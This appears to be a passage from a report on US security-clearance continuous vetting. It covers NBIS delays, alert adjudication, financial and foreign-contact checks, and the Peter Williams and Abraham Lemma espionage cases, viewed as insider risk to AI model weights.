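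Deadlines have kept slipping since the change of approach. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Performance Accountability Council postponed at least 46 percent of the NBIS-related milestones in its reform strategy. In its June 2026 strategic plan, DCSA (2026) called its deadlines for retiring old systems "commitments, not aspirations" and promised to retire one such system, PIPS, by the end of fiscal 2027. Stage 2.0 and the full Trusted Workforce reform are both due by September 2028, so if NBIS finishes a year late, both will probably be late too.

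Continuous vetting runs on the older systems, so the NBIS delay has not stopped agencies from enrolling people or receiving alerts. Cleared contractors have reached stage 1.5 even though NBIS is incomplete. But the burden on the older systems is growing. Czyz reported that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025.

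A third of the agencies in GAO's survey said that NBIS delays had disrupted their introduction of continuous vetting. One agency, whose own case adjudication system was outdated, had spent months preparing to use one planned for NBIS before learning it would be cancelled. Contractors have had similar trouble. One told GAO that its security staff had to enter the same kind of information in two systems because the move to NBIS was late.

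Some of the old systems also remain on the Office of Personnel Management's network. DCSA has owned them since October 2020 but will keep paying the office to support them until it no longer needs them.

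## What happens after an alert

*When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, a job board's guide for employers, describes an alert as an unvalidated result of a record check. Several people must make decisions before an administrator loses access, and the administrator can often keep working in the meantime.

### From the alert to a decision

DCSA (2022) divides the process into four steps: alert, assessment, investigation and determination. For the administrator arrested for drunk driving, a reviewer first confirms that the record belongs to the right person. If it does not, the case ends.

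The reviewer then checks whether anyone has already reported the arrest. The Performance Accountability Council counts an alert as actionable only if neither the administrator nor a third party had reported the matter. If the administrator kept quiet instead of telling the security officer the next morning, an adjudicator may treat the silence as dishonesty, which is a second problem in addition to the arrest.

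Two DCSA directorates then triage alerts by seriousness (DCSA, 2025). One sorts incoming information and assembles it into a "trust profile" of the person, and the other does an initial risk analysis and looks for further information. A minor matter might need only a note on file, while an arrest involving a weapon would probably go to an investigator.

Someone may then ask the administrator for an explanation and documents, such as a court record showing how the case ended. DCSA plans to do more of this through the Individual Engagement Platform, a website it launched in early 2026. According to the Performance Accountability Council, people will eventually be able to use the site to send supporting documents, message vetting staff and attend virtual interviews.

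If a serious question remains, investigators gather more facts, for example by obtaining the police report, interviewing the administrator and speaking to people who know about the incident. These interviews partly replace the scheduled ones that Top Secret holders used to have, but an administrator whose records never produce an alert may never be interviewed.

The case then goes to adjudication. DCSA makes 85 percent of the federal government's national security clearance decisions, and its Adjudication and Vetting Services office handles both the alerts and the adjudications for Defense Department contractors, as ClearanceJobs Blog's *What to Know about DCSA’s Adjudication and Vetting Services* explains. The 13 national guidelines cover:

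- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- finances, criminal conduct, personal conduct and sexual behaviour;
- alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions;
- outside activities, the handling of protected information and the use of information technology.

Each guideline describes what raises a concern and what can reduce it. The drunk-driving arrest would fall under both alcohol and criminal conduct, and a single incident several years ago would count less than a second arrest in six months. Adjudicators must also consider the "whole person" by looking at the conduct alongside the rest of someone's life. They ask how serious and recent it was, why the person did it, whether it is likely to happen again and whether it leaves them open to pressure. They must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

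The whole-person standard protects people from losing a career over a single incident. It also gives adjudicators room to reach different conclusions from similar facts, and a false but plausible explanation from a well-regarded administrator could help their case.

### When access stops

An adjudicator can close the case, let the administrator keep the clearance with a warning or conditions, or move to revoke it. Revocation starts with a Statement of Reasons, which lists the government's concerns. A contractor can answer it in writing and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. An appeal board can review the judge's decision.

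DCSA can also suspend a clearance while a case is open. The table shows how these decisions affect a contractor's access to classified systems.

| Point in the case | Who decides | Access to classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Open alert | Reviewers and investigators | Normally continues |
| Removal from a task or contract | The company or its government customer | Can stop at once for that work |
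| Suspension | DCSA | Stops while the case continues |
| Statement of Reasons | DCSA adjudicators | Can continue if nobody has suspended it |
| Final revocation | Adjudicators or, after a challenge, the appeal authorities | Ends |

A company therefore does not have to wait for DCSA before removing an administrator it considers too risky to leave in charge of a server. But the alert may prove trivial, and the company may have no qualified replacement.

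Suspending a clearance removes a person's eligibility for classified information but does not necessarily close their accounts on unclassified systems. If an administrator also looked after unclassified model weights, someone would have to decide separately whether to revoke that access.

*When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* notes that a company must still report adverse information about an employee who has resigned, and must report the departure too. The federal rule that requires these reports also protects companies from defamation claims over them. The protection does not cover what a manager tells the rest of the team.

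### Fewer alerts but more follow-up

Czyz described alerts growing to more than 100,000 a quarter, but according to Jones, the volume has been falling since the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025. Enrolment kept rising over the same period, so the fall does not come from checking fewer people. Alerts may have fallen because a first search turns up years of old records and later searches find only new ones. DCSA may also have changed what counts as an alert, in which case a lower number would not mean that there was less to find.

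The Performance Accountability Council reports that the number of pending cases in which an alert needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June). The end of reinvestigations can explain very little of this increase, since agencies had ordered only 100 reinvestigations in the previous quarter.

These cases take up investigators' time that could go to new clearances. DCSA had 100,696 investigations pending at the end of March and expected to have fewer than 100,000 by the end of September. By the end of June it had more than 152,000, and additional follow-up cases accounted for about a third of the rise. The council's main report for the quarter gives a total of only 121,000. It may leave out most of the follow-up cases, since the gap between the two totals is not much larger than the number of those cases.

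How long an alert takes to resolve is much harder to determine. Jamison reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave an average review time of 13 days at the September 2026 NISPPAC meeting. DHS classed 92 percent of its alerts as low-risk, 6 percent as medium-risk and 2 percent as high-risk.

That average depends almost entirely on the low- and medium-risk alerts. If those took 12 days, the high-risk ones could take about two months and the overall average would still be 13 days. DHS also reported handling more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, several times the number that Czyz gave for continuous vetting as a whole. DHS may be counting raw results that DCSA would filter out, or the figure may be wrong. Either way, 2 percent of that total, or 10,000, is not a reliable estimate of DHS's high-risk alerts per quarter.

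Adjudication times for new clearances give a rough idea of how long an alert case that needs a formal decision could wait. ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA takes an average of 126 days to adjudicate a contractor's initial Top Secret case and 117 days for a Secret one, longer than the investigations take (97 and 59 days). Alert cases could join a similar queue, although DCSA may put urgent ones first.

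Official timings also deserve some caution. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed from fiscal 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete. In the Performance Accountability Council's summary of the same audit, 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate and a third was wrong by more than 20 percent. The audit covered the clearance process, so it does not directly test the DHS figure, but it is a reason to seek more evidence, since that figure is a single average from one meeting.

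### What AI and automation can speed up

DCSA hopes that software will relieve some of this pressure. A DCSA official said that advanced AI can cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). This does not mean that a whole case takes hours. According to DCSA's account of continuous vetting, investigators and adjudicators still gather the facts and make the decisions.

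DCSA's automated decisions come from a service called eVetting. It follows business rules approved by the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management, so it does not need an AI model to assess anyone's character. The rules cover investigations at the Secret level and for moderate-risk public trust positions. eVetting can approve cases with no issues or only low-risk ones without a manual review, and adjudicators can use the time saved for riskier cases.

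The service made more than 102,000 favourable decisions for 34 agencies in 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The council estimates that this saved 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per decision. By June 2026, 39 agencies were using it, short of the target of 68 by October.

Those savings mostly concern getting people into jobs. The council also wants NBIS, the delayed computer system, to adjudicate low-risk cases automatically, which could give staff more time for serious alerts. But automation won't make a local police department send its report sooner, and an administrator facing revocation must still have time to reply.

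Automation also does little about people whose records don't yet show a problem. eVetting would be quickest to approve people with no debts, arrests or other known issues, including an administrator who is planning a leak. A human adjudicator reading the same file would probably approve the administrator too, but more slowly.

### What contractors complained about in September 2026

Contractors raised the delays at the September 2 NISPPAC meeting. LaToya Coleman, who runs enterprise security at the contractor ManTech, said unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving into new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to say how long cases should take and to involve facility security officers in resolving them.

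ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA has no agreed deadline for resolving alerts from industry, so a company cannot tell a customer when an employee will be available. It said an open issue can also halt a move to another contract or to a special access programme, which has tighter restrictions than ordinary classified work. Yet many of the people involved are still working in trusted positions.

An administrator with an unresolved alert may be unable to start a new job while keeping full control of the servers in their current one. This happens because refusing new access is easier than removing someone a system depends on. But if the concern is serious, the existing access is the more urgent risk.

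Companies also complained that DCSA sometimes contacts employees directly before involving the company's security officer. Security officers usually know whether someone still works for the company and how to reach them. Involving these officers earlier should help, particularly because DCSA says it has trouble contacting some of the people flagged in alerts.

Some delay in telling the company may be justified, however. An alert may concern a divorce, a debt or a mistaken match, and the company could quietly drop the employee from a contract before anyone has established the facts. DCSA could avoid some of that harm by asking the security officer for current contact details without saying what the alert is about.

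DCSA did not announce a deadline in reply. Tom Giancoli, the branch chief who gave the enrolment figures, said the agency was collecting more information on its service, including how it manages and resolves alerts. Officials said they would take the suggestion about security officers back to the agency and keep developing better measures. Participants also asked whether DCSA could separate the issues from Rap Back, which would help show how much work the new arrest notices add.

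### When a decision does not lead to action

Even a final decision does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In September 2026 the DHS inspector general published an audit of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, the part of the department that decides asylum and other immigration cases. *The Denial Was Final. The Removal Had No Owner* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes the audit in detail. On April 30, 2025, auditors found 14 employees in national security positions although the department had denied or revoked their clearances or their eligibility for such posts. Ten had stayed for an average of about seven years after the decision.

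One asylum officer had received two denials since joining in 2015. In March 2025 an appeals board upheld the second, and the security office told the officer's supervisor that the decision was final and that the officer had to leave the sensitive position. The officer was still in the same job in June.

Under the department's procedure for reaching decisions, an employee received a letter proposing the action, had 30 days to respond, could request a review by the chief security officer and could finally appeal to a board of three senior officials. But the inspector general found that policy did not specify who should remove the employee afterwards, or how quickly. It also did not specify whether someone could stay in a national security position during an appeal.

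The department disputed the report, and officials called it "simply incorrect" to suggest that these employees had held such positions for years without appropriate vetting (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). They also argued that the auditors had applied current guidance to old cases. Eight of the 14 decisions were made before the present adjudicative guidelines took effect in June 2017, and the department said the earlier rules gave it little power to remove people whose jobs did not require a clearance.

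It added that the employees had no access to classified information and did no sensitive work. The inspector general replied that the agency had never documented the restricted duties. The department counted 48 other employees who had been removed or reassigned since the 2017 change and 52 who had left during a review or appeal, but the auditors did not verify these figures. If the figures are right, the 14 were exceptions. Even so, the defence about old rules does not cover the asylum officer, whose final denial came in 2025.

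These employees were civil servants, and nothing in the coverage suggests that any of them leaked information. A contractor is usually easier to move, because the government can tell the company to take someone off the work. But limiting a person to non-sensitive duties, as the immigration agency said it had done, would be a poor safeguard if that person were a system administrator, because the privileges used for routine maintenance can also give access to the sensitive files.

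When an agency revokes someone's clearance, it also has to disable their accounts. Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*, reported on another audit by the same inspector general, this one of Customs and Border Protection. The agency had not promptly disabled 20 percent of the employee accounts in the auditors' sample after the employees left. Auditors also found more than 100 unauthorised ways for users to gain administrator-level permissions. An agency with those weaknesses could revoke an administrator's clearance on time and still leave them able to log in.

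## Financial warning signs

Financial problems are one of the most common reasons a clearance case needs an adjudicator's attention. A research review by the consulting firm EASI Consult (2010), later released by ODNI, cites a sample of 4,247 Top Secret investigations from 2008. Investigators found 846 financial issues, more than any other type except foreign influence, with 2,039.

An administrator may fall into debt, default on loans or gamble heavily before selling data, or become inexplicably wealthy afterwards. Debt can give warning in time to prevent a theft, but it usually has an innocent explanation. Unexplained wealth is more suspicious but appears only after the buyer has the data. It is still worth detecting because some thieves sell more than once.

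### What the financial guideline covers

Both signs fall under Guideline F of *SEAD 4* (2017), the directive that contains the 13 adjudicative guidelines. The reasoning is that people who fail to meet their financial obligations may lack self-control or respect for rules, and people who are financially overstretched are more likely to break the law for money. Unexplained affluence is a concern because it may come from crime, including espionage.

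Unexplained affluence is only one of the nine conditions that can raise a concern. Most of the others involve debt, overspending, unpaid taxes or gambling. The table lists the main signs and, for each, the records most likely to show it.

| Sign | Where it may appear | What can ease the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts or bankruptcy | Credit reports, court records | A cause beyond the person's control, if they acted responsibly; a repayment plan; counselling; a documented dispute |
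| Unfiled or unpaid taxes | Tax records, public notices of tax debts | An arrangement with the tax authority that the person is keeping to |
| Gambling | Seldom directly; sometimes through debts or casino reports | Counselling and clear signs that the problem is under control |
| Unexplained wealth | Suspicious activity reports, property records, financial disclosure forms | A legal source for the money |

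Suppose two administrators each default on $40,000 of debt. One had a medical emergency and is now paying the creditors in instalments, while the other could pay but ignores them. Their credit reports might look similar at first, but the one who is repaying would have the stronger case under the guideline.

A debt that is suddenly paid off also needs explaining. The money may have come from a bonus or an inheritance, or from selling stolen data, and the credit report would improve in either case.

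### Credit reports and suspicious activity reports

Credit bureaus are private companies that collect information on borrowing and repayment from lenders, who generally don't report a late payment until it is at least 30 days overdue. A typical credit report also shows any bankruptcy.

The bureaus collect this information to help lenders judge whether a borrower will repay. A standard report therefore contains little or nothing about salary, savings or investments, and US reports generally omit foreign accounts and cryptocurrency. A reviewer can see an administrator's debts but may not know whether the administrator can afford to repay them.

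The law requires financial businesses, including banks, brokers, casinos and US cryptocurrency exchanges, to file suspicious activity reports on certain transactions with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. A transaction may qualify if the money seems to come from crime, the customer seems to be avoiding reporting rules, or the payment makes no sense for that customer. The business normally has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts and must not tell the customer about the report.

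A suspicious activity report records only a suspicion, and the activity often has an innocent explanation. The business filing the report also sees only part of the customer's finances. A bank may know about a salary and a mortgage but not about an account at another bank, and foreign banks report to their own governments. Cryptocurrency transfers may leave a public record without a name attached, so linking one to an administrator can take an investigation. What counts as unusual also depends on the customer, so a large deposit stands out less if the customer often receives them.

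Investigators can sometimes look beyond credit reports. Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order behind the old reinvestigations, requires cleared people to consent in advance to government access to their financial records. Agencies can use that consent only for particular reasons, such as credible signs of heavy debt or unexplained affluence. The order also provides for financial disclosure forms from some people with especially sensitive access. These forms can cover assets that credit reports leave out, but they depend on honest answers. Bank statements are more reliable, but investigators generally need grounds for concern to obtain them.

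### Peter Williams

Even a large illegal income can be hard to notice if someone already earns a lot. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was a manager at Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between April 2022 and August 2025, Williams stole eight cyber-exploit components, pieces of software for breaking into devices, and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025 and received an 87-month prison sentence in February 2026.

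According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the facts he admitted in court, puts the first contract at about $240,000, one in December 2023 at $2 million, and the last, in June 2025, at $500,000. The broker paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and promised more for later support. Williams converted the cryptocurrency into ordinary money and deposited it in US and Australian bank accounts.

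Peter Williams bought a Tesla, a Porsche, jewellery and designer clothes, and spent more than $715,000 on luxury holidays. In June 2025 he put $300,000 down on a $1.5 million house in Washington. The charging document, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), lists 22 watches for forfeiture, seven of which were replicas.

A casual observer could have attributed much of this to his legal income. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, prosecutors put his pay at more than $2.25 million from 2022 to 2025, including over $775,000 in 2024. The $1.3 million from the broker equalled a little over half of that. Someone would have had to compare his total spending with his after-tax pay to recognise the extra money as unexplained wealth.

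Williams also showed little sign of financial distress beforehand. His brother told the court that Williams had been under financial pressure as the family's only earner. Prosecutors replied that any money trouble came from his taste for luxury. Neither side's account, as Zero Day reports it, includes a default or bankruptcy that a credit check could have found.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company began an internal inquiry and assigned Williams to oversee it. Trenchant later fired another employee, who denied taking anything. The FBI ran its own investigation and interviewed Williams on July 2, 2025, days after he had delivered the last component and completed the house purchase. At a second interview on August 6, he confessed after agents showed him receipts for the cryptocurrency payments, copies of the contracts and evidence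 that he had used anonymous email accounts. The financial records helped to prove the case, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that a bank report or vetting alert started the investigation.

### Which check could have caught him

Public reports do not establish what US vetting Williams was under, if any. The Australian Signals Directorate, his former agency, would not tell The Nightly whether he still held a clearance. The US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, although it can give foreigners limited access in rare cases. His lawyer said the tools were unclassified commercial products. He may therefore never have been enrolled in continuous vetting. The table shows what its financial checks might have found if he had been.

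| When | What happened | Check that might have reacted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | First sale, before he moved to the United States | Probably none in the United States |
| July 2023 onwards | He lived in the United States while receiving payments | A suspicious activity report, if a bank or exchange questioned a transaction |
| June 2025 | He bought the house | Property records; a credit report, if he took out a mortgage |
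| August 2025 | He moved a $300,000 payment into a bank account | A suspicious activity report, though probably too late to matter |

The best chance of a financial warning was probably a report from a bank or exchange questioning one of his transactions after he moved. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot know whether anyone filed one. A mortgage would have looked ordinary for a man on his salary, and his credit history in the United States was short.

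An alert in late 2023 would have come more than a year after the first theft, but it could still have prevented a lot of harm. Williams did not agree to sell what prosecutors call Item 2 until November or December of that year. If prosecutors numbered the items in order of sale, seven of the eight sales took place after he moved to the United States.

Williams had what prosecutors called "super user" access to Trenchant's secure network, which let him see all its data, activity and logs even though he was not a system administrator. He copied the files, so nothing went missing, and the company learned of the theft only when its code turned up elsewhere. An employer could be equally unaware that someone had copied its model weights. If the buyer kept the weights for its own use instead of reselling them, there would not even be the kind of clue that led the FBI to Trenchant.

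The sale price may also be a poor guide to the damage. Williams estimated that just two of the components were worth about $35 million to Trenchant, many times what he received for all eight. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of an earlier $1.3 million. Financial checks can detect only what the thief receives. An administrator who sold very valuable weights at a low price might show little new wealth, and one who gave them away would show none.

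### How well debt predicts betrayal

Debt is more common among known spies than among comparable people. EASI Consult considered a 2003 dissertation by Thompson the most persuasive evidence of this. Thompson compared 40 caught spies with 40 members of the intelligence community. The two groups were similar in age, sex, education, and marital and military status. Thompson counted bankruptcies, repossessions, foreclosures, payments more than 90 days late and lawsuits over money. Nineteen of the spies had at least one of these problems, compared with four of the others.

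That is nearly a fivefold difference, but 21 of the 40 spies had none of the listed problems. The study also began with known spies, so it cannot show how many people in debt go on to spy. That number must be very small. If a tenth of cleared staff have such problems, as in Thompson's comparison group, a workforce of a few thousand would include more people with them than there are offenders in Herbig's study, which counts 209 over almost seventy years.

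The result also depends heavily on what counts as a financial problem. In an earlier edition of Herbig's study, only 3 to 5 percent of the spies in each period had declared bankruptcy, and about 12 percent lived in a financially irresponsible way. Thompson counted a wider range of problems and relied on people's own accounts of their finances, which may explain much of the gap. Searching only bankruptcy records would miss nearly all spies. A credit report that includes late payments should do better.

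Oppler and colleagues studied 2,519 federal employees who had answered questions about bankruptcies, debts and tax liens on their vetting forms, to see whether past money trouble went with later financial misconduct at work. EASI Consult treats the study as evidence of a link, but the misconduct included failing to pay debts as well as theft and misuse of credit cards. Part of the link may therefore be that people who have trouble paying their debts keep having it, which is weak evidence about whether they would copy classified files.

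Debt and betrayal could plausibly be connected in two ways. Debt can give someone a motive to sell secrets, in which case paying it off should reduce the risk. Debt and rule-breaking can also both come from traits such as impulsiveness and poor self-control, which would remain after the debt was paid. Neither explanation helps much with a careful, well-paid administrator who pays every bill on time and plans a theft over several months.

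EASI Consult also warned against treating a clean financial history as evidence of trustworthiness. It found almost no research on whether people with good finances handle secrets more responsibly. None of the three main studies it reviewed measured how accurately financial history predicts a security violation.

### The case for checking finances anyway

Even a weak predictor can be worth using if the check is cheap and the response is mild. Credit checks run automatically and produce fairly objective information. They can also find problems that other checks would miss. EASI Consult found that at most 12 of the 113 people with important financial issues in the 2008 investigations also had an important issue under any other guideline.

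The strongest argument for these checks is that they allow early help. An alert soon after the first missed payments gives the person time to arrange repayments or see a credit counsellor, both of which count in their favour under the guideline. This could remove a motive for selling secrets long before anyone has to consider revoking a clearance.

The evidence suggests that help works better for debt than for gambling. EASI Consult reported that 19 to 34 percent of people relapsed after bankruptcy counselling, compared with 92 percent after treatment for compulsive gambling. But it found no study that tested whether solving someone's money problems makes a security violation less likely. Early help also depends on how agencies respond to debt, because administrators who expect to lose their jobs over a missed payment may hide their problems until they are serious.

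Deterrence is harder to measure. Someone who knows that a bank might report an odd deposit, or that an investigator might ask about a new house, may decide not to risk selling data. People who decide this never appear in studies of caught spies, so the research could underestimate the value of financial monitoring. Williams does not seem to have been deterred, since he bought a house while the FBI was investigating the thefts. But if he was never enrolled in continuous vetting, his case is weak evidence about whether it deters people who know they are being checked.

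## Foreign contacts and the duty to report them

Banks and lenders keep records of most financial transactions, but no institution keeps similar records of personal relationships. If an administrator starts exchanging messages with someone abroad, the only traces may be on their two phones and the messaging company's servers, which continuous vetting does not search. Investigators can sometimes get such records through the courts, but they first need a reason to suspect that person.

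Some relationships appear in official records, such as government travel data or a marriage certificate, but the records seldom explain the relationship. Abraham Lemma, a contractor who spied for Ethiopia, sent secrets to an Ethiopian intelligence official who had applied for a US visa in May 2022. The application gave the official's phone number and government post, and the number later helped the FBI work out who was receiving Lemma's messages. But the number was useful only once agents were investigating Lemma. Anyone running a routine check on Lemma's name would have had no reason to retrieve the official's application.

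The government therefore relies heavily on cleared people to report their own foreign contacts.

### What Directive 3 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, which took effect on June 12, 2017, sets the reporting rules. They cover everyone with access to classified information, including contractors, and anyone in a "sensitive position", a job whose holder could materially harm national security even without seeing classified information. An administrator who looks after only unclassified model weights would have to report under the directive only if an agency had designated the job as sensitive.

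| What to report | Who must report it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Private foreign travel | Everyone covered | Before leaving, normally with approval; changes of itinerary within five business days of return |
| Contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service | Everyone covered | As soon as possible |
| A continuing relationship with a foreign citizen that involves affection, obligation or intimacy | Everyone covered | As soon as possible, then again if it changes significantly |
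| Any contact with a foreign citizen that involves exchanging personal information | Everyone covered | As soon as possible |
| Foreign citizenship, or a foreign passport | Holders of any clearance | Beforehand if possible |
| Foreign bank accounts, property and direct involvement in foreign business | Top Secret holders | Beforehand if possible |

Top Secret holders must also report voting in a foreign election and sharing a home with a foreign citizen for more than 30 days. The directive does not require an administrator with a Secret clearance to report owning a flat abroad, although an agency can add stricter rules.

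SEAD 3 requires people to report foreign contacts "as soon as possible", so it is hard to tell whether an administrator who mentions a new foreign friend after three weeks has broken the rule. Ashley Jones points out in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* that many clearance websites instead give people five business days, a deadline that applies only to certain travel reports.

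It can also be hard to tell which contacts count. The directive treats online and face-to-face relationships alike and exempts "limited or casual public contact". But exchanging phone numbers with a foreign parent at a school football match is both casual contact and an exchange of personal information. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) notes that the wording about personal information was new in 2017. Some intelligence agencies already had a stricter rule that covered even passive social media connections with foreigners. ClearanceJobs considered that rule clear, but arguably overkill.

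A contact report should give the foreigner's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the relationship, and how long and how often the two people have been in touch. Agencies must analyse these reports and share anything significant with other agencies that have a direct interest in the person. Someone who fails to report can lose their clearance.

### How a contractor's report reaches DCSA

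An administrator at a private company normally reports to the facility security officer, who enters the information in the Defense Information System for Security, the clearance database that also governs enrolment. DCSA can then review it along with the administrator's other records. *New Foreign Travel Reporting Requirements for America's Elite and Secured Workforce*, an article by the law firm Tully Rinckey, explains that a federal rule of February 24, 2021, added the directive's requirements to the regulations for cleared industry and gave security officers more to do.

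Foreign travel reporting started later. DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* says that companies under Defense Department oversight had until August 24, 2022, to begin it. It also tells them to ask their government customers about extra rules for staff in especially restricted programmes. The delay reflected the size of the task, since DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* put cleared industry at more than a million employees in 12,000 facilities. A security officer has to enter these employees' trips, even though most are presumably holidays and family visits.

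The government hopes to make reporting easier through the Individual Engagement Platform, a website for dealing with vetting staff. According to the Performance Accountability Council, self-reporting through the site was due by September 2026. Direct reports would save the security officer some data entry, but the company would still need to know about any contact that affected its work.

An unreported trip may show up in government travel data, but DCSA usually has no records to check contact reports against. Without them, it cannot tell whether an administrator who reports no foreign friends has any.

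### The five-year questionnaire

Contractors also report foreign contacts in the questionnaire that they must update every five years. On the traditional version, Standard Form 86, they list foreign citizens with whom they have had close or continuing contact in the past seven years and to whom they are bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. The form also covers such contacts through a spouse or partner. Other questions cover relatives, foreign property and business, dealings with foreign governments, and travel.

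The directive can require people to report foreign contacts that the form does not ask about. An administrator who once exchanged personal details with a foreigner might have had to report the exchange at the time but could truthfully leave that person off the form, because the contact was neither close nor continuing.

The five-year interval runs from the date of the person's last questionnaire and is the same at every clearance level (Smith, 2026, *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*). Intelligence agencies and special access programmes can ask for an update sooner.

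A new form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, is slowly replacing Standard Form 86 and two others that the government has used for more than 30 years. Its questions are simpler, and some answers should eventually be filled in from earlier records. DCSA began using it for five-year updates in April 2026, but the Performance Accountability Council counted just over 300 completed forms in the quarter that ended in June. With roughly 950,000 contractors enrolled, contractors alone should file about 47,000 updates in an average quarter, so nearly everyone must still be using the old form. The council wants all vetting to use the new form by September 2027.

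The forms give the automated checks current names, addresses and passport details, and a reviewer can compare the answers with travel data or the previous form. Neither form starts a new investigation, and nobody routinely interviews the administrator or calls the people listed. A Top Secret reinvestigation at least gave an investigator a reason to ask how the administrator had met a foreign friend.

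The questionnaire still has some value as a signed statement, because deliberately lying on it is a crime and a false answer gives the government grounds to act if it later learns of the contact. But a relationship that begins a month after someone submits the form may not appear on another for almost five years, and until then only the duty to self-report covers it.

### Abraham Lemma

Lemma had a Top Secret clearance and was required to report his foreign contacts, but he was passing intelligence to one of them. On November 3, 2026, he pleaded guilty to conspiring to transmit national defence information to a foreign government. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) describes him as a former IT contractor at the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites.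 He agreed to a prison term of 120 to 262 months. AllAfrica's *Ethiopian-American Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) reports that the court has not yet accepted the agreement and will sentence him on April 14, 2027.

Lemma is a naturalised US citizen from Ethiopia. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (2023), he listed a job at a Maryland bank on his résumé before he became a government contractor, in or before July 2019. By 2023 he was working at the Justice Department during the day and running IT support in the evenings for the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The evening job allowed him to move classified files between systems. He could open other agencies' classified portals only when a State Department employee had asked for technical help with them.

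Much of the information Lemma passed on concerned an armed conflict in Ethiopia. "We have to finish these people once and for all," he wrote to a contact in December 2021, and later that day asked for drones. Prosecutors said he hoped Ethiopian officials would use the information to find and kill paramilitary fighters. An FBI official said Lemma had admitted that Ethiopian officials used it in military operations. The New Indian Express's *US contractor admits passing top-secret information to Ethiopia* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the Justice Department did not identify the operations or say whether anyone died as a result.

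The timeline draws on the plea announcement, coverage of it, and the affidavit. Most of the dates for travel, deposits and copied documents come from the affidavit, which contains the FBI's allegations. The defendant's guilty plea to one conspiracy charge does not prove every one of them.

| Date | Event | What could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | He begins conspiring with Ethiopian officials | Self-report |
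| December 18, 2021 | He sends a contact information about the conflict and asks for drones | Self-report |
| February 6, 2022 | He prints a classified document | Computer log |
| February 9, 2022 | He travels to Ethiopia | Travel data; self-report |
| April 30, 2022 | He returns and deposits $4,300 in cash | Travel data; bank record |
| August 17–18, 2022 | He deposits about $11,600 over two days | Bank record |
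| August–September 2022 | He sends satellite imagery and other secrets to an Ethiopian intelligence official | Self-report of the contact |
| December 7, 2022 | He deposits about $12,000 at two banks | Bank record |
| December 19, 2022, to August 7, 2023 | He copies text from at least 85 intelligence reports | Computer log |
| February 23, 2023 | He deposits about $11,400 in cash | Bank record |
| April 12, 2023 | He travels to Ethiopia again | Travel data; self-report |
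| April 19, 2023 | He agrees to an official's message naming a hotel and a time | Self-report |
| July 15, 2023 | He deposits about $11,800 and argues with a bank employee | Bank record; the bank employee |
| August 2–18, 2023 | FBI agents watch him read reports outside his duties and leave with notes and discs | Computer log; colleague |
| August 24, 2023 | The FBI arrests him | |

The contacts could have come to light early only if Lemma had reported them, which someone conspiring with a foreign government was unlikely to do. His trips were easier to see, but his family ties in Ethiopia also made them easier to explain. Published accounts do not establish whether he reported either trip. The directive may not have required him to report the first one, because it began six months before contractors had to start reporting travel, though his customers could have had their own rules.

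Even automated checks may have missed that trip, because DCSA was still planning in 2022 to add foreign travel to them. It is also unclear whether Lemma was enrolled at the time. A similar trip today should be easier to detect, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether visiting relatives for almost three months was unusual.

The bank records are suggestive but don't show where the money came from. The FBI counted more than $55,000 in large deposits between January 2022 and July 2023 and alleged that he split some of them to avoid reporting rules. The Washington Times (2023) described the money as payment for secrets, but the affidavit says only that the deposits coincided with his travel and handling of documents. Some deposits included cheques he had cashed, and he had two jobs. Accounts of the plea do not mention payment, so he may have acted for political reasons alone.

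The July 2023 deposit would probably have looked the most suspicious to a bank. Lemma allegedly became angry and tried to talk an employee out of filing a currency transaction report, which banks must send to the Treasury when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed one on July 24. FBI agents were watching him at work nine days later, but nothing in the affidavit suggests that the report led them to him.

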